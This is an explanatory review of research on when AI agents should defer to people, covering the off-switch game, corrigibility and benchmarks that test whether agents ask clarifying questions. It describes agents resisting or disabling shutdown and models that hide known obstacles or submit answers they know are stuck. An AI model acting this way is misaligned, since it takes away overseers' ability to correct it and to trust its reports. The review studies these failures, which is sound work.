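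For each meeting, an agent in the deployed system worked out the best action in 2,800 possible situations, which differed in details such as the user's location and the time left. Users could overrule the calculation with fixed constraints. Some barred their agents from moving meetings into the lunch hour, and others reserved certain decisions for themselves. These constraints were an early form of a scope of autonomy, and they let users tell their agents things about themselves that the agents would otherwise have learned only after many mistakes.

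Over seven months the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of these changes on their own. They never repeated the early disasters. According to Scerri and colleagues, the typical remaining mistake was asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

The people who judged the system had also built it, and no second group kept the old version for comparison. Scerri and colleagues concede that it was hard to tell whether the decisions were the best possible, because users' feedback was subjective. Still, a group would notice a wrongly cancelled meeting with the division director, so the improvement was probably real. One drawback was that some users began to arrive a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues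 (2008), in *Electric Elves*, recall that they had set out to study how agents coordinate with each other, and had not anticipated the question of when an agent should hand over a decision or the problems with privacy and social norms.

The most surprising result was that the agent asked in more situations as the model's penalty for keeping colleagues waiting rose, then in fewer as it rose further. When the penalty was low, the agent could safely decide alone because mistakes did little harm. When it was very high, the agent again decided alone, despite its poor judgement, because waiting for a slow reply would do too much harm. In the earlier example of a request with two readings, higher stakes always made a question more worthwhile, but that holds only if they do not also make waiting more harmful. An agent that notices a fault in a live payment system may have to act before its specifier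 wakes up, even though this is the decision the specifier would most want to make.

The elaborate planning wasn't always necessary. The conditions for choosing a speaker hardly varied from week to week, so Scerri and colleagues replaced the planning program for that decision with three lines of code that asked first and then acted. In a replay of three past choices, the simple rule would have closed the bidding at nearly the same time as the planning program did. But when they generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best plan involved more than one handover in 70% of cases. That figure depends on how they drew the groups, so it doesn't predict the share in software work.

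A present-day agent can gain time in more ways than by postponing a meeting. It can save an email as a draft, work on a copy of a database, or turn to another part of the job while it waits. These steps take little effort and annoy nobody, so an agent should usually try them before it acts on a guess. Scerri and colleagues treated each decision in isolation, but they point out that when an agent passes many decisions to the same person, a prompt reply to any one of them becomes less likely. With several agents per person, the response times in the formula would lengthen just when all the agents needed answers.

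### The off-switch game: why an agent might want a person to decide

Friday handed decisions over because its builders assumed the user's decisions were better. In *Electric Elves*, it made no difference whether an agent might try to avoid being overruled. An agent with a fixed goal could have a reason to try. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," meaning that an agent cannot achieve its goal once someone has switched it off.

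Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, looked for conditions under which an agent would leave its off switch alone. Their game has a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to the person. It is built to get the best result for the person, but it doesn't know $U$, while the person does. The robot moves first and can choose between:

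- acting at once and bypassing the person, which yields $U$
- switching itself off, which yields 0
- announcing the action and waiting, after which the person either allows it, for $U$, or switches the robot off, for 0.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting therefore yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, the best of the three options by the robot's own estimates.

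This works for any beliefs the robot might have. A rational person allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so waiting yields the average of $\max(U,0)$. The advantage over the robot's best choice without the person is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)\;\geq\;0$$

The advantage is never negative, because the person can pick the better option in each case, while the robot has to pick one option for all cases. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This advantage is again the value of information, where the information is the person's yes or no, and in the example it is 6 points. The original game has no penalty for interrupting the person, so the robot loses nothing by waiting.

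The robot gains from waiting only because the person's choice depends on whether the action is good. If the robot instead treats being switched off as a random event, waiting gives it some chance of acting and some chance of stopping, and it does at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself. An agent that regards a correction as an obstacle to the task, rather than as information about what the specifier wants, would likewise gain nothing by waiting.

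### Mistaken people and overconfident agents

Real people make mistakes. If the person in the example makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, the robot gets to carry out the good action with probability $1-e$ and the bad one with probability $e$. Waiting then yields

$$0.6\times10\times(1-e)-0.4\times20\times e=6-14e$$

With a 10% error rate that is 4.6 points, still far better than acting or stopping. Above about 43% it is negative, and the robot should switch itself off. So a person doesn't have to be very reliable to be worth consulting about an action this doubtful. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler wouldn't know when to stop it.

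They assumed in their calculations that people err mostly when little is at stake. Waiting would still be worth about 3.4 points with someone who wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) rejects that assumption as typically unrealistic and shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The criticism matters for delegated tasks because people may well find a database migration harder to understand than a lunch order, and so make more mistakes with the migration, which can do real damage. How often they err also depends on what the agent tells them. A specifier who sees only a one-line summary of a migration is closer to the toddler's position than one who sees which tables it will delete.

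It isn't best for an agent to obey every order, either. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers a person's preferences from their orders and acts on those preferences. If the person sometimes errs, a robot with a perfect model of their preferences can do better than one that always obeys. However, if the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes the robot more obedient, but it still does better than the one that always obeys. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore probably err towards including more.

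An overconfident agent is the harder problem. Suppose the true odds are still 60 to 40, but the robot gives the action a 98% chance of being good. By its own estimate, acting at once yields 9.4 points and waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time yields about 8.8, so it goes ahead. In reality it loses 2 points on average, when it could have gained 4.6 by waiting. It would wait only for someone who erred less than about 4% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is only boundedly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

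Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed scenarios in which programmers' errors in describing the possible goals remove the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. If the true goal isn't among those the robot considers, careful reasoning won't give it the right amount of doubt. Carey therefore recommends looking for ways to ensure obedience to shutdown commands that depend on fewer assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that people have verified. In practice, an order to stop should work even if the agent is convinced that the order is a mistake.

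Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might value it but doubt that deferring to people would teach it their true preferences. Onoda had that kind of doubt, if he really took the leaflets for an enemy trick.

The agent may also have another way to learn about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable the switch, get the information that way, and decide alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference is "hostage to the information architecture" as well as to the agent's calibration. For example, an agent with access to years of its specifier's emails can settle small gaps without interrupting anyone, which is good up to a point. But it may treat the emails as a replacement for the person, and make itself harder to correct on matters that the emails do not cover.

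Designers can't solve these problems by making the agent doubt everything. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. More doubt gave it a stronger reason to wait but reduced what it achieved, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. An agent writing software has a great many possible actions, so excessive doubt would greatly reduce what it achieves.

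These results apply to an ideal decision-maker that calculates expected utilities. Language-model agents learn their behaviour from text and training, and one that expresses doubt may not act on it. The theorem is more useful for describing what good deference would require than for predicting what current agents will do.

Later work has moved the game closer to everyday supervision. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while the person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The person can intervene only if the agent asks. Safety then depends entirely on the agent's willingness to ask, so there is good reason to give the specifier a separate way to interrupt. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assumes that the agent also knows something the person cannot observe, which is how good its proposals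 are. This seems more realistic than the original game, where the person knew exactly what the action was worth. For example, someone who wants a faster program may not know whether a proposed rewrite will speed it up.

### Asking before a mistake that nobody can repair

Other work concerns an agent that doesn't yet know which actions are dangerous. Most theories of machine learning let an agent try everything and learn from the results, which doesn't work if one of those actions is fatal. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead gave the agent a mentor. At each step, the agent can either act or ask the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent aims to get through every step without a catastrophe, so its chances of avoiding one at each step are multiplied together. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk at each step has only a 37%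 chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor on a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region gives no information about the others. An agent that asks too seldom leaves most regions unexplored and has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the agent makes so many that a catastrophe becomes nearly inevitable.

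Real situations usually have more in common than that. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that the agent can do much better if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn by standard methods and what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Their algorithm keeps a set of possible rules for how the mentor acts and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's answers. The agent asks the mentor at random times to test these rules. It also asks before taking any action it hasn't seen the mentor take in a sufficiently similar situation. As the number of steps grows, the agent's safety approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

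The share of steps on which the agent asks a question can fall very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper limit after a million steps is 10% if one number describes each situation, but about 72% if it takes ten. These guarantees cover bad cases, and a practical system might need far fewer questions. But they suggest that asking when a situation looks unfamiliar saves the mentor much work only if the agent can recognise what two situations have in common.

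An agent could be perfectly safe by achieving nothing. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high rewards for ever and the other to low rewards for ever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, but a mentor who knows can tell it in a single answer. They proved that, under similar assumptions, an agent can learn to perform nearly as well as its mentor on average while asking less and less often, even though some mistakes are permanent and it can never start again.

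In both papers the mentor always answers at once and has a policy that never changes. Electric Elves shows how much trouble can arise when the first assumption fails. The second assumption lets the agent stop asking, because an answer it got at the start is still right a million steps later. But a specifier's wishes do change, and an old answer can then be wrong even in a situation that looks familiar. An agent that has learned which actions are dangerous may be able to stop asking about those, but it would still have to check from time to time whether the goal has changed.

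## Benchmarks of whether agents ask when they get stuck

Tileworld, Electric Elves and the off-switch game suggest when an ideal agent should consult someone. Researchers test what language-model agents actually do by leaving something out of a task and recording whether they ask. Most older benchmarks (sets of test tasks with automatic scoring) gave complete instructions and checked only the result, so they could not distinguish an agent that would ask about a missing detail from one that would guess it correctly.

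*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that can ask questions but must decide for themselves when to ask. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers.

### How HiL-Bench works

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks adapted from existing benchmarks. In half of them the agent changes a real program, and in the other half it turns a plain-language question into a SQL database query. Annotators planted three to five blockers in each task, 1,131 in all. In 42% of the blockers a necessary value is missing, as when a question asks about "quick pit stops" and nothing defines "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as which countries belong to the Middle East. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for figures on northern California schools that names schools in the south.

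Annotators rejected any gap that an agent could plausibly fill by guessing, including by using a common default such as three retries. Trinh and colleagues then ran models on each task. They kept a task only if the models succeeded at most 5% of the time without a way to ask, and at least one model succeeded close to 90% of the time with all the answers supplied. An agent that fails one of these tasks has therefore usually failed because it lacked information.

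The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses another language model to compare each question with a list of the planted blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the exact answer. Otherwise, the reply is "irrelevant question". The tool rejects very broad questions and resolves at most one blocker per question. A busy person might well prefer a single message with four questions, but an agent that sends one here gets at most one answer.

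The tool also makes mistakes. In a validation test, it recognised 91% of valid questions. At that rate, an agent that asked four valid questions would have at least one rejected, and have to rephrase it, about 31% of the time.

The main score, Ask-F1, combines *precision*, the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and *recall*, the share of blockers the agent resolves by asking.

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

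The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%, so its score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. If it had found the same four with five questions, it would have scored 80%.

Ask-F1 discourages agents from flooding people with questions, but it can rank two agents in the opposite order from the person they work for. On a task with five blockers, an agent that asks one well-aimed question scores 33%, though it will fail because it still lacks four answers. An agent that finds all five blockers with 50 questions scores only 18% but can finish the task. Anyone who needs a correct result would prefer the second agent, so Ask-F1 is best read alongside the share of tasks solved.

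### What the agents achieved

Trinh and colleagues report *pass@3*, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts.

| Tasks and model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to decide whether to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| SQL: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
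| SQL: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| SQL: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks of both kinds when it had to decide whether to ask, and even its results collapsed. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the best model, 38% on SQL and 12% on software.)

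Part of the collapse occurs because an agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task, and the SQL tasks have four on average. If Opus 4.6 had a 61% chance of finding each one independently, it would find all four in only 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts on about 36% of tasks, close to the 39.3% it solved. The same calculation predicts less than 1% for GPT-5.4, which solved 17.3%, so the blockers it found must have been concentrated in certain tasks. Still, a model that misses two blockers in five will look much worse on HiL-Bench than on an everyday request with one thing missing.

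In the software tasks, the best of these four models found only 36% of the blockers. Trinh and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that models know so much about how programmers usually do things that they can nearly always fill a gap with something that looks normal. They have no such default when a question depends on an unfamiliar company's definition of an overcrowded school, so the gap is easier to notice.

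The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per task on average and usually continued with a wrong assumption. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, it used a database column that did not exist according to the accompanying documentation. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, but many were too broad or irrelevant.

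Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. It did so in 9 of 20 SQL failures in which it had pursued the wrong objective or made something up. With the ask_human tool, it still did so in 8 of 20. The samples are small and another language model classified the failures, but the results suggest that noticing a gap and asking about it are separate skills.

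Newer models do better, at least in software. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, and found 55% of the blockers in those tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 15% of the software tasks, up from 9%, but stayed at 39% on SQL. The gain of 31 percentage points between two successive models suggests that the failure to ask is not a fixed property of language models. But GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models listed, still solved only 29% of all the tasks in three attempts.

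### Gaps that appear only during the work

One experiment in the paper bears on whether the specifier has to stay available. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks and the ask_human tool, but no way to inspect the database, run queries or read the business rules. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it had full access. Recall fell least for contradictions, which are often visible in the request. For the other blockers, the agent usually had to come across the relevant table or rule before it could tell that something was missing.

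This is the most direct evidence so far that asking questions only at the start is not enough. An agent may not know that "overcrowded" needs a definition until it has searched the database and found none. The specifier may not know this either, and so may leave the definition out of the opening brief.

The size of the drop depends on the test's design, since Trinh and colleagues wanted blockers that surface during the work. They ran this comparison with only one model, on one kind of task. The comparison is between asking before and after looking, rather than before and after acting. An agent could read the whole database, then send all its questions together before changing anything. For many tasks that might work nearly as well as a channel that stays open for days, and it would interrupt the specifier only once. It would fail where the agent has to build something before the next gap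 appears.

### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open-weight model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for what it does well. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It could earn up to one more point at the end, in proportion to the share of blockers it had found.

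With these numbers, a successful question in a task with four blockers earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, and a failed one loses 0.1. Asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of success is above about 15%. If a failed question lost 0.5 points instead, the threshold would be about 48%. A company could in principle adjust this penalty to train one agent for people who like to be consulted and another for people who don't.

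The researchers trained separate versions of the model on 120 SQL tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested them on 30 held-out tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all improved. Training on either kind of task also improved the questions asked in the other, though by less. The model had apparently learned something more general than which SQL terms tend to need a definition.

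Every task in HiL-Bench contains at least three blockers, so the model never had to learn when not to ask. An agent that assumed there was always something to ask about would do well in this training but could annoy users with unnecessary questions at work. The test sets were also small. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also applies rewards to clarifying questions in software tasks, to reduce the burden on users.

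### What each question gains

Planting blockers by hand takes several rounds of human review. Pu and colleagues, also at Scale AI, automated the process for LHAW. A language model divides a complete set of instructions into pieces, estimates how much each piece matters and how easily an agent could guess it, then deletes one or two of them. Each piece is one of the four kinds of information described earlier: the goal, a constraint, an input or the context.

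Pu and colleagues then ran agents on the shortened instructions to see whether the deletions did any harm. Some deletions made every attempt fail, some made the results vary, and some made no difference. Others created a different but clear task, as when "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", and the researchers discarded those. They kept 285 variants from three benchmarks.

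The clearest results come from 100 variants of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents use various software tools. The variants left out parts of the original instructions, and a simulated user who knew those parts answered questions about them.

| Model | Solved with complete instructions | Solved with parts missing | Solved when it could ask | Attempts in which it asked | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
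| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

The three models scored 100% because the researchers kept only tasks that those three could solve. By asking, the models recovered between 43% and 67% of what they had lost. These results are more encouraging than HiL-Bench's, probably because these tasks have only one or two gaps, which are in the instructions from the start.

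Gain per question is the rise in the percentage of tasks solved, divided by the number of questions. With 100 variants, Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain of 0.17 means that it asked about six questions for each additional task it solved, while GPT-5.2 asked about 14. Even 14 questions are worth answering if each takes two minutes and the task would have taken a person a day, because the answers take only 28 minutes in total.

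An agent that rarely asks can also get a misleadingly high score on this measure. The highest value in the study, 0.24, came from Gemini 3 Pro on simulated office tasks, where it asked in only 18% of its attempts. That value represents about four additional tasks solved with about 20 questions, too few to show that the model was especially good at choosing when to ask.

Asking helped most when a constraint or an input was missing. On the MCP-Atlas variants, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate by about 41 percentage points when a constraint was missing and 43 when an input was missing. When context was missing, Opus 4.5 already solved 92% of the tasks without help, and asking didn't raise that rate. The missing-context group appears to contain only about a dozen variants, but the pattern makes sense because an agent can often work out context, such as what an abbreviation means, but can't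 work out a constraint such as someone's budget.

Replacing a detail with a vague phrase could be worse than deleting the detail. Agents given a phrase such as "the file" often made confident, wrong assumptions, whereas an omission may have been easier to notice. People often use such phrases when they delegate work because they know which file they mean.

Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent takes account of how busy the specifier is by adding a note to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. When the note described a user who was waiting to answer, the agent asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and its average progress through the tasks rose by 25.6 percentage points. When the note described a very busy user whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and its progress rose by 16.7 points. It asked fewer than half as many questions but lost only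 about a third of the benefit, so the questions it dropped had each helped roughly half as much as the ones it kept. Adding one sentence about the specifier's availability may therefore be an easy way to get a better selection of questions.

Some models again rarely asked on the coding tasks. On 100 variants of SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and solved 79% of the tasks whether or not it could ask. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask. The other models might also have solved more tasks if they had asked more often.

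### Recognising when nothing is missing

An agent that asks about everything would never miss a gap in its instructions, so a fair test must also include tasks that need no questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real reports of software problems and a shortened version of each, which GPT-4o wrote with much of the detail removed. A simulated user had the full report and could also say which files needed changing.

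The agents first had to ask the user questions. Every model did better than it had with the short version alone, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 performed 89% as well as it did when given the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B performed 54% as well. The models also differed in how they used the answers. Qwen 3 Coder would get a file's location from the user and then search the code for it anyway.

The researchers then gave each agent either the full or the short version of a report at random and let it decide whether to ask questions. When the instructions said only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the incomplete reports. When they said that asking was critical to success, that figure fell to 18%, and it asked needlessly on only 3% of the complete reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instructions. Llama 3.1 70B, given the strongest encouragement,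 asked questions on 93% of the complete reports.

Half of the reports in this experiment were incomplete, which may be far from the proportion in real work. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with a moderate instruction, under which it missed 9% of the incomplete reports and asked unnecessary questions about 24% of the complete ones. If only one task in ten were incomplete, then out of 100 tasks it would ask about 9 that needed a question and about 22 that didn't, so roughly 70% of its interruptions would be unnecessary. For Claude Sonnet 4 with the strongest encouragement, the share would be about 25%. None of these benchmarks measures how often real requests contain a blocker, so their results don't show how often a good agent should ask in ordinary work.

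Agents that did some work first asked the best questions. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked six straight away, including some it could have answered by reading the code. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a user wouldn't know.

The simulated users in all these studies reply at once, don't get tired of questions, and have the right answer whenever the original task contains it. Real people often leave out the fact that the agent needs, as in Tang and colleagues' planning sessions, or reply late, as users of Electric Elves did. Asking would probably help less with such users. However, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally vague reports contain more error messages and code than their shortened ones, so an agent in real use may have more information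 to work with when it can't ask.

### Building the question into the system

If a model is bad at interrupting its own work, a developer can give the job of spotting gaps in the instructions to a separate agent. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested this on an underspecified version of the benchmark that Vijayvargiya and colleagues used. Their system solved 69.4% of the tasks, against 61.2% for a single agent that both looked for gaps and did the task. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The gain of eight percentage points from splitting the work suggests that agents fail to ask partly because they are already busy with the task.

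*CONTRA* (2026) reports that these approaches, which still leave the model to decide whether to ask, often miss necessary questions. It proposes collecting a wide range of possible questions, then filtering out the unnecessary ones. Of the four methods compared, this one had the best combination of precision and recall with a limit of five questions per task. The agents were built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller GPT-5-mini. The filtering step resembles the value-of-information rule because it looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does.

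### Obstacles that the agent does not mention

An agent that hits an obstacle and doesn't ask about it can still mention it when reporting its work, which lets the specifier repair the result. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that these two models, released in November 2026, did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. It also reports that in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The card's summary, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), refers to "known obstacles", which implies that the models had noticed the problem and left it out.

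This is worse for the specifier than a failure to notice, because a person reading a report of finished work has little reason to look for a file the agent never found, and may build on the result for weeks. It also fits what Trinh and colleagues saw in Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes detected that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Better detection of gaps would not fix either problem.

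Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, goes further in a second review, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, based partly on other users' reactions, not a measurement, but it is a reason to doubt that better problem-solving alone will produce agents that consult the user when they should.

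OpenAI found that additional instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Someone who uses the same models through other software may not have those instructions, and would be wise to ask the agent for a list of every problem it ran into.

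## An experiment on when an answer arrives too late

An agent may notice that a detail is missing only after basing part of its work on a guess. Earlier benchmarks measured whether agents ask and how much the answers help, but not how much the timing matters. Gulati and colleagues at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tested this by supplying the missing detail at fixed points in the work, rather than letting the agent decide whether and when to ask. They then counted how often the agent still succeeded.

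The experiment used 84 of the shortened tasks that Pu and colleagues had made for LHAW. Of these, 36 came from MCP-Atlas, 18 from SWE-Bench Pro, and 30 from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work on a company's computer systems. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas. Each model attempted each task three times with full instructions, three times without the missing detail, and three times with the detail arriving at each of five points: 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the way through, for a total of 6,048 runs. The detail came in a message from the user, usually beginning "By the way", and the agent had no way to ask for it.

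The percentages are of the average number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. MCP-Atlas tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so an answer at 10% came after the first or second action. A program filled in the messages from templates, and not all of them were clear. For example, a colleague who received the message "I'm looking at last month of 2022. Also, 0.50." would ask what the 0.50 meant.

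### Why an answer loses value

Gulati and colleagues expected answers to lose value as the agent committed itself to a guess. They express this as an upper limit:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(t)\;\leq\;\mathrm{VOI}(0)\,\bigl(1-C(t)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathrm{VOI}(0)$ is the value of having the detail from the start, $\mathrm{VOI}(t)$ is the value of getting it at time $t$, and $C(t)$ is the share of the work the agent has already committed.

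Suppose an agent has to send ten invitations, and the request doesn't give the date of the party. Each correct invitation is worth 10 points, and without an answer the agent would put the wrong date on all ten, so learning the date at the start is worth 100 points. Once the agent has sent four invitations, $C$ is 0.4 and the answer is worth at most 60. It is worth less if the agent has to write to the first four guests again and one of them still turns up on the wrong day.

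If the four invitations are only drafts, the agent can correct them in seconds, and the answer keeps nearly all its value. So the deadline for an answer depends less on how long the agent has been working than on how much of the work it can still redo.

The paper's definition of $C$ does not account for this. It defines $C$ as the fraction of the actions so far that depend on the missing detail. That fraction would be 100% after the first invitation, so the formula would make an answer worthless with nine invitations still to send. The limit makes sense only if $C$ is the share of the whole task that the agent can no longer correct. Gulati and colleagues did not measure $C$ separately, so their results show how fast answers lost value but do not test the formula.

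They predicted that an unclear goal would cause problems early, because it affects almost everything the agent does. A missing input affects only the steps that use it, so they expected answers about inputs to lose value gradually.

### What happened on each benchmark

The results are pass@3 scores. The second column gives the number of task-model pairs behind the five timed results. The table leaves out the results for missing constraints on two benchmarks. On MCP-Atlas (23 pairs), agents scored 0.12 with or without the constraint, and between 0.13 and 0.17 when it came partway through. On TheAgentCompany (15 pairs), every score was zero.

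| Benchmark and missing detail | Pairs | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas: input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas: context | 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
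| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: context | 12 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| TheAgentCompany: goal | 65 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany: input | 50 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

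The steepest decline was for goals on MCP-Atlas. Agents that learned the goal at 10% did almost as well as those with full instructions, but at 70% the answer no longer helped. In one task, the agent had to supply data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and the user wanted CSV, a plain table. Agents that learned this at 10% produced CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had built around a different format and had to discard three to five actions. At 90%, every model had finished in the wrong format.

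Success fell more slowly with delay when an input was missing than when the goal was, but full instructions also added less, raising success from 0.33 to 0.57. An answer 10% of the way through the work achieved about half of that gain, and an answer at 30% or 50% achieved only about an eighth. When the goal was missing, an answer at 30% still achieved a quarter of the corresponding gain. MCP-Atlas therefore only weakly supports the paper's advice that questions about inputs can wait until somewhere in the first half of the work.

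On SWE-Bench Pro, even very late answers helped. Learning the goal at 90% raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, about two-thirds of the gain from full instructions. This is most likely because an agent can edit its code until it submits it, and the tests are run only on the final version. Another reason is that an answer at "90%" could come early in the agent's work. Some of these tasks took a single action with full instructions, so all five answers arrived right after the first action. An agent that lacks a detail may also work for much longer than a fully informed one, so that "90%" falls well before the end.

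The results on TheAgentCompany show little about timing because the tasks were too hard for these models. Even with full instructions, the models solved only 20% of the tasks used to test a missing goal, 29% of those used to test a missing input, and none of those used to test a missing constraint. For missing goals, perfect timing could have raised the success rate by at most eight percentage points.

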